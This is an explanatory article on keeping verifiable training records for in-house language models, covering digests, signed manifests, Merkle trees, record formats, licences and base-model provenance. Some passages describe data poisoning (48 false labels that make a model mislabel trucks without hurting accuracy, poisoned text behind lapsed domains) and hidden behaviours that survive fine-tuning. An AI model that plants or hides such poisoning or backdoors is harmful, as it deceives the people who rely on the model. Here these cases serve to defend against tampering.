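# Training lineage for in-house language models: signing, replaying and checking the record of what a model was trained on

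## What a training record is and which questions it must answer

Training lineage is the linked set of records behind a set of model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). It covers the data, the model that the work started from, the code, and each training step in between. It matters to any organisation with an in-house model, meaning a language model that the organisation trains, or adapts from someone else's weights, under its own control. Sooner or later a customer, a regulator, a court or one of its own engineers will ask what the model was trained on. The weights are little help because, as *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out, nothing in them links back to the training data by default. The answer has to come from somewhere else, and the places where people usually look are poor sources.

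Staff memory is a poor substitute for a training record. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, partly on two collections of books called Books1 and Books2. According to a timeline by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), OpenAI stopped using the collections in late 2021 and deleted them in 2022. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued in September 2023. Unsealed court papers showed that the two researchers who had built the collections no longer worked at the company, according to the newsletter Ben's Bites. OpenAI first gave "non-use" as the reason for the deletion and then backtracked, according to Hershberger's *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets* (2025). In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion, because they could help show that any infringement was wilful,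 which would raise the damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Few model owners have to explain data from a pirate library, but it is common for staff to leave and files to be deleted, and for lawyers to have to reconstruct what happened years later.

The usual written substitute is a model card, a document published with a model that covers its intended use, test results, limits and sometimes its data. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) notes that readers must take a card at face value, because nothing stops the publisher from lying in it, and that cards are often vaguer about training data than about other things. Many models have no card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67.04% of the models on Hugging Face, the main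 public site for sharing models.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic inventory tool over 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found dataset information for 39.35% of them and a licence for 73.14%. Nearly every entry had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. These figures depend on the tool's accuracy as well as on what publishers disclosed. The tool left the intended-use field empty for every model, probably because it failed to extract the information rather than because every publisher omitted it.

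A spreadsheet or an ordinary experiment log is more detailed, but anyone with the right permissions can change last year's entries. Afterwards, nobody can tell whether an entry dates from the training run or was written later, for example in response to a legal complaint.

### Where the owner's knowledge starts

Training usually happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of plain text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example prompts paired with the desired answers, and preference tuning trains it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. An organisation can also do continued pretraining, which means taking a base model that somebody else has already trained and training it further to predict the next token in the organisation's own text.

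How much of this an owner can record depends on the stage at which it began training the model. An organisation that trains from scratch has handled every document itself and can, in principle, record every one. If it continues the pretraining of a base model, it can record the text it adds but must rely on the supplier's account of the earlier training data. If it only fine-tunes, even a complete record of its own training may cover almost none of the text the model was trained on.

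An imaginary insurer downloads an open-weight base model (one whose weights anybody may download) with 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill 16 gigabytes. The insurer continues the model's pretraining on 6 billion tokens from 12 million policies, claims files, letters and regulations, which average 500 tokens, or roughly a page, each. It then fine-tunes the model on 40,000 examples, of which an outside model wrote 15,000 (37.5%), and finally trains it on 10,000 preference pairs.

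The insurer doesn't know what its supplier trained the base model on. Suppose it was 15 trillion tokens, the upper figure that Hohensinner and colleagues give for FineWeb, a public dataset of web text. The insurer's 6 billion tokens would then be 0.04% of the plain text behind its model, and even a perfect record of the insurer's own work would leave the other 99.96% for the supplier to document. The 15,000 examples from the outside model leave a smaller gap of the same kind. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that such examples can pass bias and proprietary text from one model to another, which adds a second layer of uncertainty about sources.

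### What a signature asserts

For the part that the insurer does control, there are only a few tools for keeping a record that nobody can change unnoticed, and none is specific to AI. The basic tool is the digest, a short fixed-length fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file. With the common hash function SHA-256, a file that contains only the word "hello" has a digest beginning 2cf24dba, while a file that contains only "Hello" has one beginning 185f8db3. The full digest is 64 characters long whether the file holds one word or 16 gigabytes of weights, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same digest.

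Suppose the insurer's corpus consists of three files containing policies, claims and letters. A manifest lists each file with its digest and descriptive details such as source, licence and date. The manifest is also a file, so it has its own digest, which identifies the exact contents of the three files and their descriptions. If someone changes a comma in the letters file, the file's digest no longer matches the one in the manifest. If they then update the manifest to hide the change, the manifest's digest changes.

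To answer the lawyer's letter, the insurer's data engineer first signs the manifest with a private key that only she holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that her key signed exactly these bytes. She can also sign an attestation, a statement about a file identified by its digest. In it, she states that the weights with a given digest came from a training run that took this manifest as input. Last, she enters the signed statements in a transparency log, a public or shared list that people can only append to, so that the entry shows when each statement existed.

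*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), industry guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, sorts signed claims about models by their content. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives something like a test score. Each claim ends with "as attested by identity A".

A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement may still be false. If the corpus had a fourth file, of scanned medical reports, which the engineer forgot or preferred not to list, the signature on her manifest would still verify. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes that readers decide beforehand whose claims they will trust, and trust an author less after catching a false one. Signing helps them do this because a false signed manifest is evidence against the signer, whereas anybody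 could have entered a false value in a spreadsheet.

The engineer should sign early, because an insider could tamper with the model between the end of training and its release. Her statement should identify the model by digest rather than by name, since a name like "claims-model-final" can later point to a different file. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that training claims are rarely tied in this way to the files they describe. Their position paper proposes a checkpoint for such claims but reports no experiments yet.

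### Where the practice comes from

Training records grew partly out of earlier documentation formats. *MetaGAI* (2026) dates model cards to 2019 and Data Cards, which document a dataset's origins and collection, to 2022. Both rely on people to fill them in honestly and provide no way to check the entries.

The other ancestor is computer security. After the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites, engineers built Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where a site's operator can spot a certificate that nobody should have issued. After attackers got into the software supplier SolarWinds in 2020, Sigstore applied the same idea to software. Meiklejohn and colleagues, who recount this history, stress that such logs detect misconduct but don't prevent it. A developer using Sigstore logs in to prove their identity, receives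 a short-lived certificate, signs the software, and records the signature in a log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it. Of two related standards, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers how a program was built and from what source, and a software bill of materials lists its components.

Google (2023) proposed using SLSA and Sigstore for models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* later announced version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. An older option on Hugging Face lets publishers sign uploads with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found it used on fewer than 2% of models.

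### What went in, and what made a difference

Hohensinner and colleagues use "provenance" for where data came from and "lineage" for how it changed afterwards. The training lineage an owner needs covers both, along with the base model and the code. It does not show which data influenced a particular output. If the insurer's model generates a statement that a certain policy excludes flood damage, the owner can use the lineage to confirm that the policy was among the 12 million documents, but the model may have learned the answer from a different document or from the base model's training.

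Training-data attribution methods estimate which documents influenced an output. In *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), the best ranker found on average 52.2% of the right documents within its first ten guesses. An owner answers the wrong question by offering such an estimate as a record of what the model was trained on, or by offering that record as an explanation of an output.

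### The questions an owner gets

Authors and their lawyers ask the owner, "Did you use this document?" The owner computes the document's digest and looks for it in the manifest. A match is good evidence that the document was used, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a copy with different line breaks has a different digest and the manifest may be incomplete.

The record must also state the licence under which the owner used the data. The owner should write it down on the day of collection, because there may be no licence information to find later. An audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, which Hohensinner and colleagues summarise, found public datasets with no licence specified. Cryptography can't supply the missing information afterwards. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls even a proof that a training run went exactly as described "hollow" without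 credible claims about the data.

When a dataset turns out to be bad, the owner has to search the record in the opposite direction, from the data to the models, to find which models to withdraw. *Our Own Jev* (2026), a paper on small decision-making models, describes a recent case involving a public training corpus. On 27 September 2026 the corpus's author removed 1,994 rows, because the documents behind them were test items of another benchmark, and asked people to leave those rows out of future training. The team retrained one of its models, with 2 billion parameters, without the rows, and the model's score on a 300-item test of financial sentiment fell from 71.7% to 48.7%. The paper concludes that its finance results very probably depend on the withdrawn rows, and names two other models, of 1 billion and 35 billion parameters, that the team has not retrained. The team could not have reported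 this without a record of which model was trained on which data.

Most owners would find this harder. Dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked, according to research that *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites. Owners also can't count on being warned about a problem with a dataset. No standard process exists for withdrawing one, according to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), and in a study of six prominent withdrawals, the creators of three gave no reason. Sometimes a correction is public but never reaches the data, which matters to an insurer that trains on regulations. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) tested 2,082 official corrections to EU acts against a legal training dataset and found 1,989 of the passages still in their erroneous form.

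A training record must also show whether the training data contained test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. If it did, a good score may reflect little more than recall. *Our Own Jev* compared all 968 of the withdrawn documents with five of its own test suites and found no exact match, though this check would miss paraphrases. The insurer can run the same comparison on its corpus, fine-tuning examples and preference pairs, but not on the data its supplier used.

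A training record must also show whether the model now running is the one the organisation approved. Often the running file is different because engineers have quantized the model, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. At 4 bits per weight, the insurer's 16-gigabyte file would shrink to about 4 gigabytes, ignoring overhead, and the small file's digest would bear no relation to the large one's. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None recorded enough about how its publisher had made the file for an outsider to recompute it bit for bit under the paper's protocol.

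Liu and Tsai note that a signature on the small file would show who published it, but not that it was faithfully derived from the approved weights. The problem is mostly missing records. They took four repositories that disclosed their inputs, supplied what the model cards left out (a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part), and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on standard x86 processors. The insurer does its own quantizing, so it can record those settings at the time and sign one more attestation that lists both digests.

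## Recording and signing the training corpus

An owner can record its own corpus more completely than any other part of the lineage, because its staff collect and handle every document. They have to record it as they go, because once the model exists, it may be impossible to find out which of two nearly identical letters was kept in the clean-up. Staff first note each document's source and terms, keep a copy, and give the copy an identifier and a digest. They then log every step that changes or removes text, freeze the resulting corpus, and sign it before training starts.

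### Where each document came from, and on what terms

The insurer's 12 million documents come from several sources. Its lawyers wrote the policies, customers, doctors and repair shops wrote much of the claims files, and governments published the regulations. For each source, the data engineer records who supplied the documents, when, through which system or web address, and under what terms. She keeps a copy of the terms because the page that states them can change.

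Terms other than a copyright licence can also restrict training. If the insurer told its customers that it would use their letters only to settle claims, that promise could rule out training on them whatever the copyright position. Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets to both people and software, can record such conditions. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every description to name a licence and allows it to add conditions of use for all or part of the dataset. One example in the specification limits a health dataset to non-commercial research on Alzheimer's disease, in a form that a program can check. The insurer could mark restricted letters in the same way and have its collection software skip them.

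A required field can still be filled in incorrectly, and owners who download public datasets often start from bad information. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace AI datasets back to their origins, carried out the audit of more than 1,800 text datasets that Hohensinner and colleagues summarise. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) gives the audit's best-known finding, that the licence was missing more than 70% of the time on popular dataset-hosting sites. Some of those datasets may still have a licence, which the creators stated in a paper or on their own site but the uploader left out.

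So the engineer should look for the original release and record both the licence and where she found it. A wrong licence is more dangerous than a missing one because a plausible entry gives nobody a reason to check it. A dataset may also contain texts with their own terms, in which case one licence for the whole file isn't enough.

### Keeping the bytes as well as the address

Whoever runs a website can change the text at a given address. Suppose the insurer lists the address of a regulation in March and downloads the text for training in June. If the regulator posted a correction in May, the list stays the same, but the model learns from different text than the engineer reviewed. If the site's domain registration lapsed in between, a stranger could have bought the domain and put anything there, including text meant to poison the model.

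A digest taken at the moment of review would expose the change, but the insurer needs the stored copy to recover the old text. At roughly four bytes per token, 6 billion tokens take up about 24 gigabytes, or one and a half times the size of the model's weights, so storage is no obstacle.

Publishers often leave the digest out. It is optional in Croissant, though MLCommons strongly recommends it for datasets with version numbers. For "live" datasets, which keep changing, the specification advises against giving a digest for any file that is still due for updates. In its example, a set of stock prices has one file per year, and each file gets a digest only once its year is over. This suits the publisher, because a digest that goes out of date every evening only produces error messages. But a company that trains on the current year's file in October has no published digest to check it against.

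The specification's second stock-price example avoids the problem by saving each day's data as a new file that is never changed, so each file can have a digest immediately. The insurer can do the same with any source, whatever the publisher does, by saving each download under its date and never overwriting it.

The owner's software should also recompute each digest rather than copy it from the description. Several examples in the Croissant specification have 32 characters in the SHA-256 field, and one has 40, but a SHA-256 digest has 64. These errors are harmless in an example, but if the owner copied such a value from a real description, it could never match the file.

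Keeping copies has a drawback when the documents contain personal data. If a customer has a right to have her letter erased, the insurer may have to delete the stored text while the digest stays in the signed list. The signature still verifies, but nobody can read the text behind the entry or search it for similar text.

### Every step from raw text to training text

Before training, software usually drops some of the raw documents, merges duplicates, strips out names and turns scanned pages into text. Suppose the insurer collected 15 million documents, a filter removed 1 million that were empty or in the wrong language, and deduplication removed another 2 million, leaving the 12 million (the first three figures are invented for the example). For each step, the engineer saves the digests of the input and output lists, the version of the code and its settings, and the identifiers of the removed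 documents with the reason for their removal. Anyone can then check whether the counts add up, and if they don't, a step is missing from the log.

When deduplication software finds the same article in two sources and keeps one copy, the log should record which copy it kept and which it discarded. Otherwise, if a publisher asks whether the insurer used its article, the engineer could find the publisher's copy on the list of removed documents and answer no, even though the same text went into training under another source's name. The two copies may also have different licences.

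A step that rewrites text should record a digest of the original and a digest of the result. The first lets an author find a document, and the second identifies the text the model learned from. Croissant uses a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) vocabulary to describe what a file derives from, which activity produced it and who was responsible. A publisher can attach these terms to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. In one of the specification's examples, every image label is linked to the person who wrote it, along with that person's age and gender. Records this detailed can themselves become a store of personal data. MLCommons warns that software reading a description has to interpret borrowed vocabularies itself, so one company's tools may ignore the provenance another company recorded, even if both use Croissant.

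The same vocabulary can mark text that a machine wrote. Another example in the specification attributes a column of labels to a program called SyntheticDataGenerator. This works when the publisher knows what the program wrote and discloses it. The insurer knows that an outside model wrote 15,000 of its fine-tuning examples, but it doesn't know how many of the customer letters it received in the past few years chatbots wrote, and the letters carry no label.

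CIQ's *Rocky Linux founder Gregory Kurtzer builds OpenWALDO* (2026), the launch announcement of a shared training corpus, describes the worry that models' answers become training data for later models and quality falls with each round. Researchers call this model collapse. The announcement gives no figures for how much machine-written text is in circulation or how much of it does damage, and CIQ sponsors the proposed remedy. The insurer can still take the simple precaution of recording each document's date and whether its authorship is human, machine or unknown. Most of the recent letters will have to be marked "unknown", but if the question becomes pressing later, the date at least lets the engineer separate out the letters written before chatbots were common.

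### One value for 12 million documents

The finished list has 12 million entries. At 32 bytes per digest, the digests alone take up 384 megabytes. That is easy to store, but sending it to every author who asks about one document would be clumsy and would reveal the digests of all the others. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. It is a tree of digests whose single top value, called the root, commits to every item below it.

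With four documents, A, B, C and D, the engineer first computes a digest for each. She joins the digests of A and B end to end and hashes the result, then does the same with C and D. She then joins the two resulting digests and hashes them to get the root. If someone later changes a comma in C, its digest changes, and so do the digest for the pair C and D and the root.

To prove to C's author that C is on the list without showing her A, B or D, the engineer sends her D's digest and the digest for the pair A and B. She hashes her own copy of C, joins that digest with D's and hashes again, then joins the result with the digest for A and B and hashes once more. If she gets the root that the insurer signed, C was on the list, because nobody knows a practical way to find another document that leads to the same value.

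Each doubling of the corpus adds one level to the tree and one digest to the proof. Twenty-three levels cover about 8.4 million documents and 24 cover about 16.8 million, so the insurer needs 24. A proof for any of its documents contains at most 24 digests, or 768 bytes, and a laptop can check it in well under a millisecond.

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, applied such a tree to about 9,600 recordings of road traffic. Each entry at the bottom covers the recording's identifier, its label (such as "truck" or "car") and the digests of the sound file and its processed version, so changing either the label or the sound changes the root. The insurer could build its entries from the identifier, the source, the licence and the digests of the original and rewritten text. After signing, any change to a licence would be detectable. The fields need fixed lengths or separators. Without them, "12"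 followed by "3" and "1" followed by "23" both become "123", and two different entries would have the same digest.

A proof also leaks some information about the neighbouring document, because the lowest digest in the proof is that document's hash. If the document is a form letter in which only a six-digit claim number varies, the recipient can generate all million versions, hash each one and see which matches. The usual defence is to add a random value to each entry before hashing and to reveal it only to the person who receives a proof for that entry. At 16 bytes each, the random values for the whole corpus take up 192 megabytes.

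These proofs don't cover near-copies, because adding a single space to a text changes its digest. A proof that the insurer used an article doesn't show whether the corpus also contains forty lightly edited versions of it. The engineer can also prove that a digest is absent by sorting the entries by digest and showing the two adjacent entries between which it would fall, provided somebody has checked that the whole list is in order. This proves only that those exact bytes are absent, so the corpus may still contain the same article with a new headline.

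The engineer can narrow this gap in two ways. She can compute a second digest from a copy of each text in lower case with uniform spacing, which catches duplicates that differ only in capitalization or spacing. To find looser matches, she needs a similarity search, which compares overlapping runs of words. The search works on the text rather than on digests, which is another reason to keep the bytes.

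### Freezing the snapshot and signing it

When the list is final, the engineer copies the training text to storage that nobody can overwrite, gives the snapshot a version number, and signs it. She also records how the snapshot divides into training and test portions. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that began with signed histories for photos and video, warns in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that an attacker can corrupt a model by tampering with that division or with the order in which the model receives the data. If the insurer adds documents a month later, it creates and signs a new version and leaves the old one unchanged.

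The list should be signed before training, because a list signed afterwards could have been altered in the meantime. Signing early also lets the training program check the data against the signature. In Dahme's design, the program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the value doesn't match the signed one. This catches tampering that test scores can miss. In Dahme's experiments, 48 false labels made the model mistake most trucks for cars while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme's paper is a preprint by one author at an investment firm and its dataset is tiny, but the check scales well, since hashing the insurer's 24 gigabytes takes minutes.

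The insurer can sign the corpus using a format that the industry has already built for models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing tool computes a digest for every file in a bundle, writes the digests into one manifest and signs the manifest. It stores the signature in a separate file, so it doesn't have to alter or repackage the data.

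The bundle can mix weights, settings and datasets. Sigstore still described dataset signing as a plan when it announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, but Maruseac and colleagues list datasets among the things the format can cover. To avoid a manifest with 12 million file names, the insurer could pack its documents into 1,200 files of 10,000 documents each, about 20 megabytes per file, and use the Merkle tree for individual documents.

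According to Maruseac and colleagues, in June 2025 the format had a place for extra notes but did not yet support them, and information about training data sources was still under discussion. The engineer can work around this by adding the Croissant description, the log of processing steps and a small file with the Merkle root to the bundle. One signature then covers these files and the text, so nobody can swap the description for a more flattering one without invalidating the signature.

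### Whose key signs, and what a public log gives away

A signature is useful only if the reader has reason to believe the key belongs to the insurer. OMS does not require a particular kind of key. Maruseac and colleagues list certificates from a company's own certificate system, self-signed certificates, keys without certificates, and Sigstore.

If the insurer uses its own key, it can sign offline without telling anyone. But somebody has to guard the private key for as long as the signatures matter, which may be ten years or more for a training record, and replace it when the person who holds it leaves. A thief who copies the key can sign a false manifest and put any date on it. The insurer could do the same, which will worry a sceptical reader.

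Sigstore leaves no long-lived key to steal. Its certificates, which can belong to a person or an automated job, last just long enough to sign one model. According to Sigstore, the owner keeps the certificate and a proof of the log entry with the files, so that a reader can still check the signature long after the certificate expires. The owner can also monitor the log for unauthorized signatures in its name, such as those made by a rogue employee. The weak point is now the login, because an attacker who takes over the engineer's account can sign as the engineer, though the signature will appear in the log.

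Each certificate in the public log names an identity, so anyone can see that a certain e-mail address or build system signed something at a certain time, and a competitor could work out roughly how often the insurer prepares a new model. Entries are permanent, so an employee's address stays in the log after she has left. Signing with the identity of the automated job keeps personal addresses out. The documents are safe because the log holds digests, and nobody can reconstruct the 12 million letters from a Merkle root.

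A company can also run a private Sigstore instance. This discloses nothing, but it leaves the company in control of its own log. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes the problem with such control for a related kind of record, the log of an AI agent's actions. Each line in that log contains the digest of the line before, so a later edit shows unless every digest after it is recomputed. An operator who holds the only copy can do that, and so can delete a day's entries and present a file with no visible flaw. The remedy is for a witness outside the company to store the number of entries and the latest digest from time to time.

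An insurer with a private log could send those two numbers to its auditor every week. The auditor would learn almost nothing about the corpus but could later tell whether the log had lost an entry. For most owners, that seems a fair compromise between publishing a log and storing many keys. However, no witness can detect a document that nobody recorded.

Records kept for a long time also need signatures that will stay secure. Dahme points out that a large enough quantum computer would break the signature schemes in common use, and that somebody could then forge provenance records that appear to date from today. Dahme therefore signs with ML-DSA, a scheme that the American standards institute NIST approved in 2024 to resist such machines. An entry in an outside log also helps, because a forger in 2040 could imitate a signature from 2026 but couldn't add an entry to copies of the log that other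 people saved in 2026.

### What each record format can express

A signature makes later changes to the description of the corpus detectable, but the description still needs a format. Five candidate formats overlap considerably. SPDX and CycloneDX grew out of the software bill of materials and later added entries for AI.

| Format | What it can express about training data | Signature |
|---|---|---|
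| Croissant 1.1 | Files and their digests, internal structure, licence, conditions of use, origin down to a single value | None of its own |
| SPDX 3.0 dataset profile | How someone collected and prepared the data, its size, known bias, sensitive personal data | Needs a separate tool |
| CycloneDX | Datasets as components beside software and models, with the people responsible for them | Optional |
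| C2PA | Digests of data files, and which datasets and base model went into a model | Built in |
| Apache Sourcelume | Origin, chain of custody and licence of a dataset, and each dataset's share of a model's training | Built in |

Croissant describes the data in the most detail but records little about which model was trained on it. SPDX and CycloneDX suit a company that already keeps software inventories and wants to include datasets in them. C2PA notes that SPDX 2.3 files carry no signature, so an attacker could change the digests inside them. It suggests signing the files with its own system.

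C2PA is strongest at linking data to models. A signed C2PA manifest lists a file's "ingredients", which for a fine-tuned model are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. A photo file can contain its manifest, but a plain text file has no room for one, so the manifest goes in a companion file, and careless copying can separate the two. C2PA also lets a model's publisher declare whether others may train on the model's output. An insurer that buys 15,000 examples generated by an outside model would want to look for that declaration and save it.

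Apache Sourcelume is the newest of the five. It became a full project of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source programs, in August 2026. It adds signing and a public registry to the descriptions that Croissant and the others produce, rather than competing with them, according to *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026). Jamie Goodyear, who chairs the project, says in the announcement that a signed record is a form of accountability, not an endorsement.

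Sourcelume began with records for datasets, which its developers tried out on DFM Mímir, a public training corpus whose report lists its datasets in tables. They added records for models after somebody asked for a model's provenance in machine-readable form and they had nothing to send. A model's record points to the records of its datasets and gives the token count and share for each. It also has a setting that marks the producer's disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. Nierbeck and Goodyear defend the "undisclosed" option, arguing that an open refusal is also information. Readers can at least count open refusals, which they can't do when companies say nothing.

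The insurer could list every source behind its 6 billion tokens, but it would still have to choose "partial" for the whole model because it can't list what its supplier used. The setting is also only the producer's own claim.

For a corpus that stays inside the company, a Croissant description within an OMS-signed bundle provides most of what is needed with existing tools. Sourcelume becomes worth considering once outsiders need to look up the record, and C2PA once the corpus contains many images or recordings that already have signed histories.

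### Starting from a corpus that others have documented

An owner can avoid part of this work by using text that somebody else has already traced. Common Pile and Common Corpus are large public collections intended to include only public-domain and openly licensed text, and both come with source and licence information. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, launched OpenWALDO in August 2026 with a similar aim, and wants a community to maintain it. Contributors sign off on what they submit, and a bill of materials is supposed to connect sources and licences with the training runs and models that use them. CIQ suggests that a company use the shared corpus as a checked baseline and add its own private data. The launch announcement doesn't say how large the corpus is, so for now OpenWALDO is better evidence that people want traced text than that much of it is available.

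These projects mostly save research into sources. The insurer might want a few hundred million tokens of general English alongside its claims files, so that the model doesn't lose its everyday language in continued pretraining. If it scraped that text itself, it would have to establish the terms for many thousands of websites. With a documented corpus, it can import the entries with the text, and if someone else finds an error in one, it can use the correction.

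The insurer still has to check the licences, because people post other people's writing under open licences they had no right to grant, and a collection that relies on the stated licence repeats the mistake. Many open licences require credit to the author, so every filtering step must keep the authors' names. Public corpora also change, as the withdrawal of 1,994 rows in September 2026 showed, so the insurer should save and sign its own copy, as it would with any other download.

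A documented corpus is most useful to an organisation that trains a model from scratch. The insurer can use one only for the text it adds to its base model.

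## Finding out where the base model came from

The largest remaining gap in the insurer's lineage is the record of the trillions of tokens behind the base model, which several companies may have trained in turn. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia made AceReason-Nemotron-7B by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek had started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A company that downloads Nvidia's model would have to ask three suppliers about training data, though it has dealt only with Nvidia.

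Further training doesn't reliably remove what a model learned earlier. Chang and colleagues, who work at Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, cite experiments in which hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in a model survived later fine-tuning. Some traits may not survive, but a new publisher's name on a model is no evidence that the effects of earlier training are gone.

### Taking in the weights

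The engineer handles the base model like any other download, before any training. She checks the publisher's signature, if there is one. She then pins the model by recording the exact revision in the publisher's repository and a digest of every file, saving a copy, and setting the training program to refuse anything else. She also pins the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because the same weights with a different tokenizer amount to a different model.

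If the publisher hasn't signed anything, the digest shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was downloaded. Cisco warns that claims such as "trained from scratch" often go unchecked.

Next she saves the licence text and lists any conditions that might start to apply later. Some licences set limits by company size, so a clause that doesn't apply today could apply after a merger. If the base model was derived from other models, she does the same for each of them.

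She then collects whatever the publisher has stated about its data and asks for the rest. Chang and colleagues suggest that a full list would contain earlier checkpoints, merges with other models, major datasets, any models that wrote training text or scored answers, and anyone who can still update the model after deployment. They note that the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them, so a European insurer has some legal basis for asking.

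Her record should show how she knows each thing. For the imaginary insurer it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Digests of weights, tokenizer and settings | Computed by the insurer |
| Publisher | Signature valid | Checked by the insurer |
| Parent model | None | Publisher's claim |
| Training data | Public web text, 15 trillion tokens | Publisher's claim, no list of sources |
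| Models that wrote training text | Unknown | Asked on 3 March, no reply |
| Licence | Text saved, one revenue limit | Read by the insurer's lawyer |

A blank field could mean that the answer is "none", that the publisher refused to answer, or that nobody asked. An entry of "unknown", with the date of the question, at least shows later readers that the insurer asked.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

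Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Its launch post did not mention that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The origin came out when a developer known as Fynn found an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in data from Cursor's API and posted it on X, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

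Moonshot's tokenizer team then tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's, as BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* recounts. The team concluded that Composer 2 was Kimi with further training, and publicly questioned one of Cursor's founders about the licence and payment. The conclusion was right, but a shared tokenizer is weak evidence for it. Cisco points out that StableLM and Pythia share a tokenizer even though the two models are unrelated.

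Moonshot's official account, by contrast, congratulated Cursor and said it was proud to see Kimi K2.5 "provide the foundation", in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March. The statement also said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor confirmed the origin too. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission, and the company promised to be clearer about provenance in future announcements.

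Whether Cursor broke the licence is harder to say. Kimi K2.5's public licence, as BestHub describes it, requires a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Cursor's revenue was reportedly about $2 billion a year, or some $167 million a month, which is over the limit whether it applies per month or per year. BestHub also argues that Cursor was over the limit, but bases this on investors' $29.3 billion valuation of the company rather than on its revenue. But Cursor had a commercial agreement as well as the public licence, and Robinson said that it complied with the terms through its partners. Moonshot's statement confirms that the use was authorized but doesn't mention the display requirement, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement replaced that requirement.

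An owner with a private agreement should keep it with the model's record. Some of Moonshot's own staff apparently didn't know about this one.

Robinson's figure of a quarter is a share of the computing, not of the model's knowledge, and it has no bearing on whether the licence applies. By the same measure, the insurer's base would account for nearly everything, since each token takes about the same amount of computing to train on.

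### Comparing weights

If Cursor had published Composer 2's weights, people could have identified its base model by comparing them with other models' weights, without needing a leaked label. Fine-tuning usually changes existing weights only slightly, whereas two separate training runs start from random numbers and end up with weights that have almost nothing in common.

The standard measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated. For two independent random lists of a million numbers each, the cosine is almost always within a few thousandths of zero. If fine-tuning adds a change 5% as large as the original weights, in an unrelated direction, the cosine between the old and new weights is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999.

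Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit builds on this difference. It first compares the two models' settings, such as the number and size of their layers, without loading any weights. If the settings are inconclusive, it computes five signals from the weights. Two come from the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. One measures how the tokens lie in relation to one another, and the other measures how large their numbers are, which reflects how common each token was in training. The third signal compares the small normalization layers, which fine-tuning barely changes, and the fourth compares how the weights' overall magnitude varies from the first layer to the last. The fifth is a direct cosine comparison on a sample of matching layers. The kit combines the five into a score between 0 and 1, and Cisco used 0.70 as the dividing line in its test.

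The quick first stage, which compares settings, is not fully reliable. Cisco writes that models with identical settings "can be confidently classified as related", but it also says that settings can't show whether somebody copied the weights or trained them independently. An owner who wants evidence should check the weight signals in every case.

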